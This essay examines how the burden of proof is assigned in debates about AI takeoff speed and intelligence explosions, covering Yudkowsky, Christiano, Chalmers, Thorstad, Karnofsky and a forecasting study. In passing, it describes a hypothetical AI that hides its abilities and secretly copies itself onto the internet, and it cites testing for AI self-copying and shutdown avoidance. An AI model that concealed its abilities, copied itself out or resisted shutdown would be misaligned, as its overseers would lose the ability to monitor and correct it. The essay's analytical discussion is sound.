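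Yudkowsky's example was a conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil about Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Kurzweil's graph continued the trend unchanged even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. But the trend came from human engineers, who think at a roughly constant speed. If computing speeds double every 18 months and the engineers then start running on the computers, the next doubling takes 18 months, the one after nine and the one after that four and a half, so speeds become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe this figure, since real progress would run into physical limits. But extending the old trend also assumes that chips become harder to improve at exactly the rate that their designers get better. The smooth forecast therefore needs support as much as the explosive one does.

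He then turned to human evolution for evidence of how hard it is to keep improving a mind. By his dates, *Homo erectus* appeared 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and *Homo sapiens* appeared 1.8 million years after that. If each improvement had been far harder than the last, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. Brains also grew, even though the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being much use, better neural wiring would have let the brain shrink and save energy. Instead, better wiring seems to have made a larger brain more worthwhile. In a post announcing the report, Yudkowsky warned against treating the growth in brain size as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with size.

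He concluded that steady pressure from natural selection had produced steady gains in intelligence, and that a mind using its own growing intelligence to become more intelligent should therefore speed up. He expected any such mind either to stall early or to grow rapidly, with few cases in between.

Three named fossils are thin evidence, an objection Yudkowsky anticipated. Selection for intelligence also probably became stronger as hominids came to depend on it, so later gains may have needed more evolutionary effort than the dates suggest. He answered that this effect has a limit, because a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population. If each improvement had brought very little benefit, evolution would almost have stopped. But fitness measures reproductive success, and as he acknowledged, a slightly cleverer hominid might have won many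 more mates without being much better at solving problems. The record still counts against the idea that minds become exponentially harder to improve on the way to human level. It doesn't provide a value of k for AI, and Yudkowsky conceded that his model made "only vague qualitative predictions".

His step from evolution to AI also relies on a default assumption. He saw no reason why minds should suddenly become much harder to improve just above human level, and he gave low probability to irregularities that nobody had observed. He therefore presumed that difficulty changes smoothly, while Christiano presumes that results do. The two presumptions can conflict, because with strong feedback a gentle increase in difficulty can still let results speed up within weeks. An appeal to smoothness therefore can't settle the matter without a reason to expect one curve to be smooth and not the other.

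### Whether AI developers differ from evolution

Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee comparison was that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, while AI developers are. This rests on his more general claim that a process gradually improves what it selects for but can change other things abruptly. A response to *Are there simple changes to chimps*, an online question about whether small changes could help chimpanzees build up culture, adds that the argument depends on culture being useful but bringing little immediate gain in fitness, while people aim for usefulness. It does not require people to be better optimisers than evolution. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* also attributes the human leap to causes specific to evolution.

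Yudkowsky answered that evolution wasn't selecting humans for technology either, but they became capable of it anyway. He thought this revealed something about how general intelligence works, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. But he accepted that the path to generality should look "at least somewhat different" when developers aim for it. Christiano persuaded Alexander that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. Alexander also said on Astral Codex Ten that Yudkowsky kept using the comparison after urging people to reason about causes instead of analogies. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but its argument supports only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

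Christiano's reply weakens the evidence because it explains the human leap without assuming that AI will make a similar one. But it applies better to improvements that people have neglected than to ones that nobody has discovered, because a company can't add an idea to its product before someone thinks of it, however profitable the idea would be.

Heavy investment partly fills this gap. Christiano said in his exchange with Yudkowsky that it is easier to make rapid progress on things that people have spent little on. This might explain AlphaGo, since DeepMind put a large team on a problem that single programmers had worked on before. He estimated that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and expected this to rise to something like trillions before the most dramatic changes. A single team would find it much harder to leap ahead of an industry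 that had already spent so much looking for improvements.

This reply depends on investment arriving before the most extreme changes. Christiano said that if those changes came as early as 2025, important assumptions behind his forecast would have failed. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started. Competition makes progress smoother only if developers can use each improvement when it becomes available.

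### The mirror-image essay

In a 2018 essay, Christiano goes through the arguments for a fast takeoff and explains why each might fail. He concludes that all of them are consistent with continuous change and so do not undermine it. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano keeps returning to smooth progress without ever arguing for it, and treats it as established once he has weakened each counterargument. Yudkowsky asked what readers would make of a "mirror-universe essay" that assumed a fast takeoff and picked apart the arguments for a slow one.

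Such an essay would take a fast takeoff as the default and discount each piece of evidence for a slow one. It would argue that ships and chess programs improved gradually, but they are narrow technologies and may be a poor guide to general intelligence. Companies want to sell weaker AI systems early, but regulators may not let them. AI will help with research before it can do all of it, but that stage might last only a week. The essay would conclude that all of this evidence is consistent with a fast takeoff, so the default stands. Few gradualists would accept this argument. If they reject it because it gives no reason for its default, they need to give a reason for their own.

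The complaint is only partly fair to Christiano. He did argue for his default by explaining why people usually build a slightly worse version first and why competition encourages them to. But his explanation supports gradual improvement in AI systems better than it supports gradual effects on the world over several years, and Yudkowsky was right that the second needs its own argument. Yudkowsky was also right to object to the essay's conclusion. Evidence can be consistent with a slow takeoff and still make a fast one more likely, just as dark clouds are consistent with a dry day but make rain more likely.

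Reversing the default is useful partly because defaults tend to go unexamined. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that a position defended at length can look like a huge structure that might topple, while its rivals seem simpler because nobody has examined them as closely. A default has the same advantage, because its supporters don't have to list its assumptions until somebody challenges it.

The mirror test treats the two essays alike, so it favours neither conclusion and doesn't make a fast takeoff the default. Yudkowsky described his counterexamples as "non-ruled-out models". Such models are enough to show that Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, but not that it is false. To argue that a fast takeoff is likely, Yudkowsky has to rely on human evolution and the feedback argument, despite their limits. Gradualists can likewise pass the test by citing independent evidence, such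 as AI Impacts' study of past jumps, but they have to defend its relevance to AI.

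## Whether an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim

The philosophers David Chalmers and David Thorstad have openly placed the burden of proof on opposite sides. Chalmers set out an argument for an intelligence explosion in 2010 and asked critics to say which step fails. Thorstad replied in 2024 that explosive growth is so implausible at the outset that its advocates need strong evidence, which he argued they had not supplied.

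### Chalmers's argument "absent defeaters"

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned I. J. Good's short argument into a series of premises. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that people will build AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, with each premise qualified by "absent defeaters".

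A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that could prevent an explosion as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. Diminishing returns, for instance, are not a defeater. If it gets harder for each generation of AI to produce a better one, the ability itself is running out, and the third premise is false.

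Shortages of resources are harder to classify. Chalmers allowed that they could count either as defeaters or as a sign that the machines lack the ability to build better successors. The choice affects who bears the burden of proof, though Chalmers thought it mattered little. If a shortage of chips is a defeater, a critic who predicts one has not contradicted his conclusion. If it means that the machines lack the ability, Chalmers has to show that there will be enough chips.

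The third premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of systems is 10% more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never reaches 22%. Chalmers offered little evidence that the gains would stay proportionate. He mainly pointed to Alan Turing. He thought Turing's design abilities were only slightly better than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer, while most people design nothing important.

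Chalmers put a burden on both sides. Opponents must say which obstacle or defeater they expect, and proponents must argue that there will be none. His paper drew 26 commentaries, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* he judged that his attempt to get critics to be specific had partly worked. Three of the seven wholehearted sceptics dealt with his arguments in detail. But none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he thought his case might largely depend on.

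He also passed on a parody of Good's argument that a teacher had suggested to him after a talk. In the parody, we teach someone to be a "superteacher", who teaches better than anyone alive. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would believe this, probably because there are limits to what a human brain can learn. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish an intelligence explosion. Advocates also need evidence that AI design differs from teaching.

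### Thorstad's five reasons

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving machines would then grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad shows how fast this growth would have to be. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates have faster growth in mind, usually hyperbolic. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Chalmers's conclusion doesn't require growth this fast. Doubling every two years could be enough for his "within decades", and that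 would not be a fast takeoff.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- The claim is extraordinary, by which he means that its prior probability is low, so only strong evidence can make it credible.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- One bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers could make nine-tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, it would run only ten times faster.
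- Resources and physical laws set limits. The best circuits already have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

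The bottleneck argument implies a limit to acceleration, but that limit may be high. Research that went ten times faster would make a decade of progress in a year.

The argument about computing power depends on the scale used to measure progress. Thorstad points to the same steady gains in chess ratings that Yudkowsky had noted, and to similar gains in Go. But these ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had similarly conceded that his own argument would almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure of intelligence. Until the two sides agree on a measure, it is hard to say how much growth would be extraordinary.

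The first reason also adds less than it seems to. If the prior is low because ideas run out and bottlenecks appear, this reason double-counts the others. If the prior is low because such growth is rare, Thorstad needs a reference class in which it is rare. His main historical example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, forecasters extended the hyperbolic trend and got an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites shows population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

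### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate that research productivity across the economy may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady.

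Computer chips are the most relevant case. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 by greatly increasing labour and capital as the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, since the remaining discoveries would be just as hard to make. Human research slows down partly because a large stock of knowledge is hard to keep track of, and he accepts that AI would be better at this.

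These figures seriously weaken one of Bostrom's arguments. His equation sets the rate of improvement in intelligence equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. If an AI's optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, the AI improves exponentially. Bostrom got hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes growth proportional to I². To support this assumption, he supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But the effort had not been constant, so the record suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

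Rising difficulty does not rule out an explosion. A comment on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online summary of Thorstad's paper, points out that progress can still accelerate if the research done by AI grows faster than the difficulty of the next step. Suppose that doubling an AI's ability doubles the research it can do but makes the next doubling 1.5 times as hard. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last, and if the first takes a year, all the rest take only three more. If each doubling is instead three times as hard as the last, it takes 50% longer, and progress slows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar condition from a formal model, and Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for a singularity already allow for diminishing returns.

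On this test, the chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they look. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. An eighteenfold rise in difficulty over that period means that each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. Had each doubling also doubled the amount of useful research, progress would have accelerated sharply. That is a large assumption, since factories take years to build and Thorstad denies that intelligence keeps pace with hardware. But his best-documented example of diminishing returns doesn't show that they are steep enough to prevent an explosion. He and his opponents both need to estimate how quickly difficulty rises compared with research output.

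### Whether such growth is unprecedented

According to the same comment, accelerating growth is not extraordinary at all, because the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run and expecting an old pattern to continue is not a wild claim. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer found that population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. Under that rule each doubling takes half as long as the last, which is hyperbolic growth.

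Thorstad uses this same kind of growth as a warning. It lasted for most of human history, so it is not unprecedented, but it stopped long before population became infinite. The long record weakens the case for a very low prior on accelerating growth in general, but it does not support the idea that AI could go through the whole process in months.

Thorstad's opponents also question why the growth has to be "sustained". One reader of the summary asked why an explosion would need to last more than a few days. The reply was that a short burst of acceleration would end like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. How far growth goes is probably a better measure than how long it lasts. Ten doublings multiply intelligence about a thousandfold, whether they take 20 years or 20 days. Ord makes a similar point about hyperbolic models. He isn't sure that anyone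 in the field expects a quantity to reach infinity, and a hyperbola could describe AI well only briefly and still cover a very large range of abilities.

Thorstad thinks the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but AI researchers do not treat it that way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the median researcher in a large survey gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of intelligence. The researchers may be wrong, since none of them has seen this happen, but it is odd to call a claim extraordinary when a typical specialist gives it a 20% chance.

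*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, accepting that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is most reasonable for predictions of growth over many orders of magnitude. A prediction that AI research will go several times faster for a few years needs much less evidence.

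### Turning "that's too wild" into a number

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky examined a common reaction to forecasts of transformative AI, that they are too wild to believe without exceptionally good arguments. He had shared this reaction himself. Karnofsky was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. By transformative AI he meant AI powerful enough to create a qualitatively different future, in particular AI that could automate everything people do to advance science and technology.

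Karnofsky suggested that people who react like this usually have some simple way of looking at the question that makes the claim seem very unlikely. If a founder says their start-up will be the next Google, for instance, one thinks of the huge number of start-ups that were not. Each way of looking at a claim gives a prior, which determines how much more evidence the claim needs. He worked through several of these priors for AI.

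One reason to call an intelligence explosion an extraordinary claim is that few centuries can be the most important in history. Karnofsky thought the present century had a 15 to 30% chance of being the most important. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on whom one counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior for any given century is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Karnofsky replied that this is not an average century. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones combined. He also thought it reasonable to give a 10% chance that people would launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, or an average of one in 1,000 per century. By his own account, this was still about 100 times too low to support his estimate.

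Another prior comes from the effort people have already put into AI. An Open Philanthropy report on "semi-informative priors" examines what someone could forecast knowing only how long people had been trying, how much they had invested, and that they had not yet succeeded. It adapts an old method for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

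The simplest version is the rule of succession. If every possible success rate is initially equally plausible, the chance of success after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). The report took 1956 as the start of serious work on AI, which meant 65 years of failure by 2021. The rule then gives a 1 in 67 chance of success in the next year and a 15 in 81 chance, or about 19%, of at least one success in the next 15 years. After 10,000 years of failure, the chance for the next 15 years would be 0.15%. A few decades of failure are therefore weak evidence that success is far off.

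The rule is too generous, though, because with no failures yet it gives an even chance of success in the first year. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300 instead, the probability for the 15 years after 2021 falls to about 4%. The choice of unit matters too. The report also measured effort by researchers' time and by computing power, both of which have grown quickly. If effort doubles every ten years, the next decade will contain about as much of it as all earlier decades combined. Its estimates for AGI, beside Karnofsky's own for transformative AI, were:

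| By | Report's range | Report's best guess | Karnofsky's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1–18% | 8% | More than 10% |
| 2060 | 3–25% | 13% | About 50% |
| 2100 | 5–35% | 20% | About two-thirds |

Karnofsky concluded that anyone who brings in evidence about AI itself does not face an enormous burden of proof. That seems fair for these dates. The size of the burden depends heavily on the sceptic's prior. Raising a probability from 13% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7, while raising it from one in 1,000 to 15% takes a ratio of about 180.

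Karnofsky also considered the complaint that technologists have always said human-level AI was close. A review of past forecasts found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts often exaggerate it. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The excitement of the early 1980s seems to have been mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. He therefore saw little reason to discount careful new forecasts heavily.

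### Which of these priors apply to speed

All these forecasts are about when transformative AI will arrive, not how fast takeoff will be. Someone could accept every figure in the table and have no view on whether takeoff will last a week or ten years. The unlikelihood of a special century doesn't favour either duration. Past hype shows that some researchers were bad at predicting dates, which is at most a weak reason to distrust them on speed. The count of failed years doesn't apply to takeoff, because those were failures to build AGI, and no AGI has yet existed that could take off or fail to. With no trials, the rule of succession returns one half, which is the assumption it started with.

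Economic history does apply to takeoff, because it concerns rates of growth. World output has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, and AI had not visibly sped up that growth when Karnofsky wrote. This is evidence against any takeoff that would show up in output, including Christiano's slow takeoff. Karnofsky replied that growth had mostly been accelerating over the longer run, so the steady period might be a "blip". One Open Philanthropy analysis projected the longer trend forward and got explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Another, which defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year (enough to double the economy in under three years), found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

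Economic history therefore provides no strong presumption against very fast growth, though Karnofsky said it made him more sceptical of transformative AI before 2036. It provides even less evidence about a fast takeoff, which might be over before it showed up in yearly figures.

### AI as a normal technology

A more recent sceptical view rests less on limits to intelligence than on how slowly societies change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both transformed the world. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, and they expect its effects to take decades because people and organisations need time to adopt a technology after it is invented. On this view, anyone who expects AI to spread much faster than earlier general-purpose technologies has to explain why.

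In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) combine this default with an expectation that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in AI will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They criticise both people who assume superintelligence would remove such obstacles and people who look no further once they have found one. In their view, the next question is whether drug testing could become faster. This qualifies their default, because if institutions can reform, the slow spread of earlier technologies is a less reliable guide to AI.

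They propose collecting evidence about AI that improves AI instead of relying on a presumption. They are repeatedly testing whether AI systems can carry out open-ended research. In the first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the systems wrote.

Yudkowsky had also expected regulation and slow adoption to hold back AI's economic effects, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that there would be no economic warning before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. The disagreement is about how much AI has to work through other people. A new drug can't help patients until doctors are allowed to prescribe it, but an AI that improves its own software inside its developer's data centre doesn't need a hospital or a customer to adopt anything. The history of electricity and the internet is good evidence about how quickly AI products will spread, but much weaker evidence about how quickly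 AI could improve inside the company that makes it.

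## How the burden is shifted in the course of an argument

People usually shift the burden of proof without saying so, by asking for an example, a scenario or a bet. Whoever can't produce one then seems to have lost. The 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano contains most of these moves, and both men made them.

### Examples and scenarios

In his 2018 essay, Christiano doubted that AI was missing a "secret sauce", an insight that would turn a nearly useless system into a powerful one. He asked believers in a fast takeoff, insofar as they relied on history, for "canonical examples" of technologies that had developed this way. Yudkowsky answered with humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, and transformers, the design behind modern language models. He then complained that Christiano had avoided discussing particular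 technologies that had improved smoothly, "because then you might see how those cases might not apply". Christiano had named earlier applications of AI as the closest analogies, but had not discussed them one by one.

Asking for examples is fair if the person asking says what would count and puts their own examples to the same test. Otherwise they can dismiss each answer for a new reason. Christiano offered a test during the exchange. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than was spent on it, although even a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked because it had worked well. The test was reasonable, but he had not yet applied it properly, since he guessed that AlphaFold 2 was worth too little to count while admitting that he had no idea what it was good for.

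Yudkowsky also described how a fast takeoff might happen. In his story, a company uses an AI to help build smaller AIs, then sets the next version to work on itself. Excited by the results, the company gives it ten times the computing power. The AI becomes general enough to realise that it should hide its abilities, and it builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. He added that readers tend to treat such a story as the "lynchpin" of his whole worldview and think they have refuted him once they imagine the smallest deviation from it.

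This complaint is justified when the scenario is only one of many. Suppose that a fast takeoff could happen in ten mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a probability of 3%. Ruling one out lowers the total only from 30% to about 28%. But if all ten require an AI that can greatly improve its own software, an argument that no AI could do this counts against all of them. A critic who attacks a detail of one scenario therefore needs to show that the others depend on it too.

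Yudkowsky made the same kind of demand of Simplicio, an invented opponent who suggests that some less general AI might double the world economy first. Yudkowsky asks him "what kind of AI, exactly", and also why anyone should think about such a "weirdly specific scenario". Simplicio has no acceptable answer, because Yudkowsky can reject a vague scenario as empty and a detailed one as arbitrary. Yudkowsky then thought of a suitable scenario himself, in which a language model persuades voters on Twitter to accept open borders and more housing, and world output doubles in four years. So the lack of a scenario in Christiano's essay was weak evidence that none existed.

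### Predictions and bets

Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI. One candidate was Codex, OpenAI's new coding assistant, whose value he expected to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He suggested that Christiano could bet on his own forecast while Yudkowsky bet on "literally anything else but that".

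The two views might agree about the near future, in which case this reluctance would not be a sign of weakness. Yudkowsky expected little to change before the end of the world, and Christiano noted that a bet on that end could not pay out until it came. If an event is equally probable under both views, seeing it happen is not evidence for either.

Christiano had a better reason to press the point, because Yudkowsky had written that people who accept Hanson's arguments get "caught flatfooted" by systems like AlphaGo and GPT-3, which implies that his own view had predicted better. Christiano said he could accept a disagreement with no consequences before the end, but then Yudkowsky should not claim credit for successful predictions. That seems right. Unlike someone who relies on an argument about thresholds, someone who cites a track record takes on a duty to make forecasts that could damage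 it.

Evidence can also count against a vague view. Suppose Christiano gives 80% to steady growth in some product, and a rival who thinks anything could happen gives it 25%. Steady growth would then favour Christiano by 3.2 to 1, and any other result would favour the rival by 3.75 to 1. The comparison requires only a probability from the rival, not a definite forecast.

In the comments on the published exchange, Christiano conceded that it might be best to agree to disagree, and that if so, it had been "particularly bad of me to try to claim the epistemic high ground". He and Yudkowsky did find one clear difference. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would meet a challenge based on the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave about a 1% chance for 2024.

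### Words that fit any outcome

A takeoff that is "slow" in Christiano's sense can still happen in a short time. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that confusion over this has wasted a great deal of people's time. Its author had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took longer. But if progress is smooth, AI starts helping to develop AI earlier, so the whole process may finish sooner.

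The word "slow" also affects who seems to need evidence. One commenter on the post remembered people dismissing Yudkowsky's view as science fiction and recommending Christiano's as the sensible alternative. Yet the commenter recalled Christiano comparing his slow takeoff to an industrial revolution 100 times faster than the original, which would take 18 months if the original took 150 years. Another commenter thought Christiano expected more like five to ten years. Even so, people seem to have given his view the benefit of the doubt they normally give predictions of ordinary change, partly because of its name.

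The word "continuous" causes a different problem. Yudkowsky pointed out that some step in any process is "continuous on some level", so a gradualist could find earlier systems that led up to even the most violent takeoff. He tested this on Christiano's prediction that AI would first double the speed of AI research, asking whether it would be enough for a narrow program to design a chip that let researchers write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said no, because the output of the whole field had to double, after allowing for every real bottleneck. When Yudkowsky asked what would follow if human gatekeepers always held the field back, Christiano replied that in that case "I will have been wrong".

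That answer is a good model because it specifies which outcome would count against the view. Yudkowsky's view was harder to test. He said it would not be badly contradicted if the decisive technology brought no big jump on existing tasks when it first appeared, or if AI first raised economic growth to 10% a year. He accepted, though, that such growth would look much more like Christiano's forecast.

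Several commenters on the post about "slow" takeoff wanted to replace the labels with a starting point, an end point and the length of time between them. One asked how long it would take to get from AI that triples the work of research staff to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. Another cared most about the time between senior officials realising what is coming and AI systems becoming able to take over the world. Someone who predicts "two years" for either period can't later claim to have been right whether it took six months or ten years.

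### Possibilities nobody has ruled out

In his mirror-image essay, Yudkowsky criticized the habit of treating a default as confirmed whenever the arguments against it might fail. But an unrefuted alternative explanation can properly weaken evidence. Christiano's explanation for the human leap was that evolution was not selecting for technology, and he argued in his essay that the prior probability of this explanation limits how much the leap can reveal about intelligence.

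To see why, suppose that his explanation has a 50% chance of being right, whether or not intelligence naturally comes in large jumps. Suppose also that if it is right, a leap like the human one was certain. The leap then had at least a 50% chance of happening even if intelligence improves smoothly under direct selection. The leap can't be more than twice as probable if intelligence comes in large jumps, so the likelihood ratio is at most 2. In general, the ratio is at most 1/p, where p is the prior probability of the explanation. If p is 10%, the ratio could be as high as 10, which would make the leap quite strong evidence that intelligence comes in large jumps.

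Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward facts often have low priors. Those priors are the right thing to argue about, because an unrefuted possibility weakens the other side's evidence in proportion to its probability but doesn't support the side that raises it.

Yudkowsky drew the same distinction when he discussed Christiano's argument that heavy investment would stop any one team from leaping ahead. He thought that major advances often come from outside the main area of investment, as the first aeroplane and the first atomic pile did. He accepted that AI could come to resemble chip manufacturing, where rivals all pursue many small improvements that add up. But he objected to having this "thrust upon us as a default", and held that anyone who says the industry *will* look like this has to explain how they know.

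### Advice to say less

Some advocates have concluded that they should avoid detailed arguments. After a public debate in which the programmer George Hotz raised challenges and Yudkowsky defended a fixed position, one commenter on a summary of the debate argued that people who warn about AI take on "a huge burden of proof" when they set out every complicated reason for expecting disaster, while their opponents need only nitpick and cause confusion. The commenter compared this to teaching general relativity to an audience that had never heard of it while someone kept interrupting. The commenter recommended making a few broad arguments, citing expert opinion to shift some of the burden, and leaving opponents to struggle with the technical details.

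Yudkowsky had noticed a similar problem. If he ignored essays like Christiano's, people found them comforting, but if he replied, his concrete language made it easier to imagine objections.

The advice to leave out details makes sense for an hour on stage, where an audience can't check ten technical steps. It is bad for finding out whether a fast takeoff is likely, because those details are the parts that someone could test. Another commenter replied that the most extreme scenario needs an AI that has goals, keeps them stable, improves itself rapidly and has the means to kill everyone, so refuting one of these steps refutes that scenario, though not more moderate worries. The original commenter denied that stable goals or rapid self-improvement were necessary. They could have this useful disagreement only because somebody had spelled out the steps.

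### Intuitions that people can't explain

Yudkowsky wrote that "a set of intuitive generalizations from experience" ruled out the smooth world he saw in Christiano's essay, but that he did not know how to convey those generalizations. He had tried to teach people to see the flaws in such arguments but thought he had failed.

Readers' responses to the 2018 essay suggest that intuition affected them too. One said that the section on chimpanzees had moved them towards expecting a continuous takeoff, because they hadn't noticed how little evolution had selected chimpanzees for general intelligence. Another, who already knew Christiano's position, had expected such a thorough defence of it to be more convincing and moved the other way. This reader described themselves as "very much a person of the click", someone who tends to understand things all at once, and was struck that Christiano did not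 share the intuition.

Under probability theory, reading a careful argument for a claim can reasonably lower a reader's confidence in it. Suppose a reader gives a continuous takeoff a 50% probability and expects, with 75% confidence, that the essay will raise this to 60%. To be consistent, they must expect to fall to 20% if the essay is less convincing than they hoped, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Christiano made much the same point in reply, saying that people who know his views should move away from them half the time when they hear his arguments. Strictly, the expected gains and losses must balance, but they need not occur equally often.

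An intuition can be good evidence, since people with long experience often recognise a pattern before they can describe it. But others can't inspect it, so they have to judge it by its results. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had confirmed his, while Christiano said that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky answered that it is important to say such things in advance, and gave Dario Amodei some credit for doing so with GPT-3 and its predecessor. Without earlier forecasts, it is hard to tell whose intuition was more accurate.

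### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied whether a long, well-organised discussion could do better. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It concerned the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not takeoff speed itself. A catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

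The researchers recruited two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting, and two experts in the field. The concerned group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

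| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

All the figures are group medians. Not all of the small movement came from the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208.

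The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap between them. Disagreement about the next few years doesn't explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether testers would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. Near-term economic effects, which are central to Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, were not a strong crux.

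The groups started from different defaults. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The groups also disagreed about what could meet a burden of proof. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics mostly did not but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

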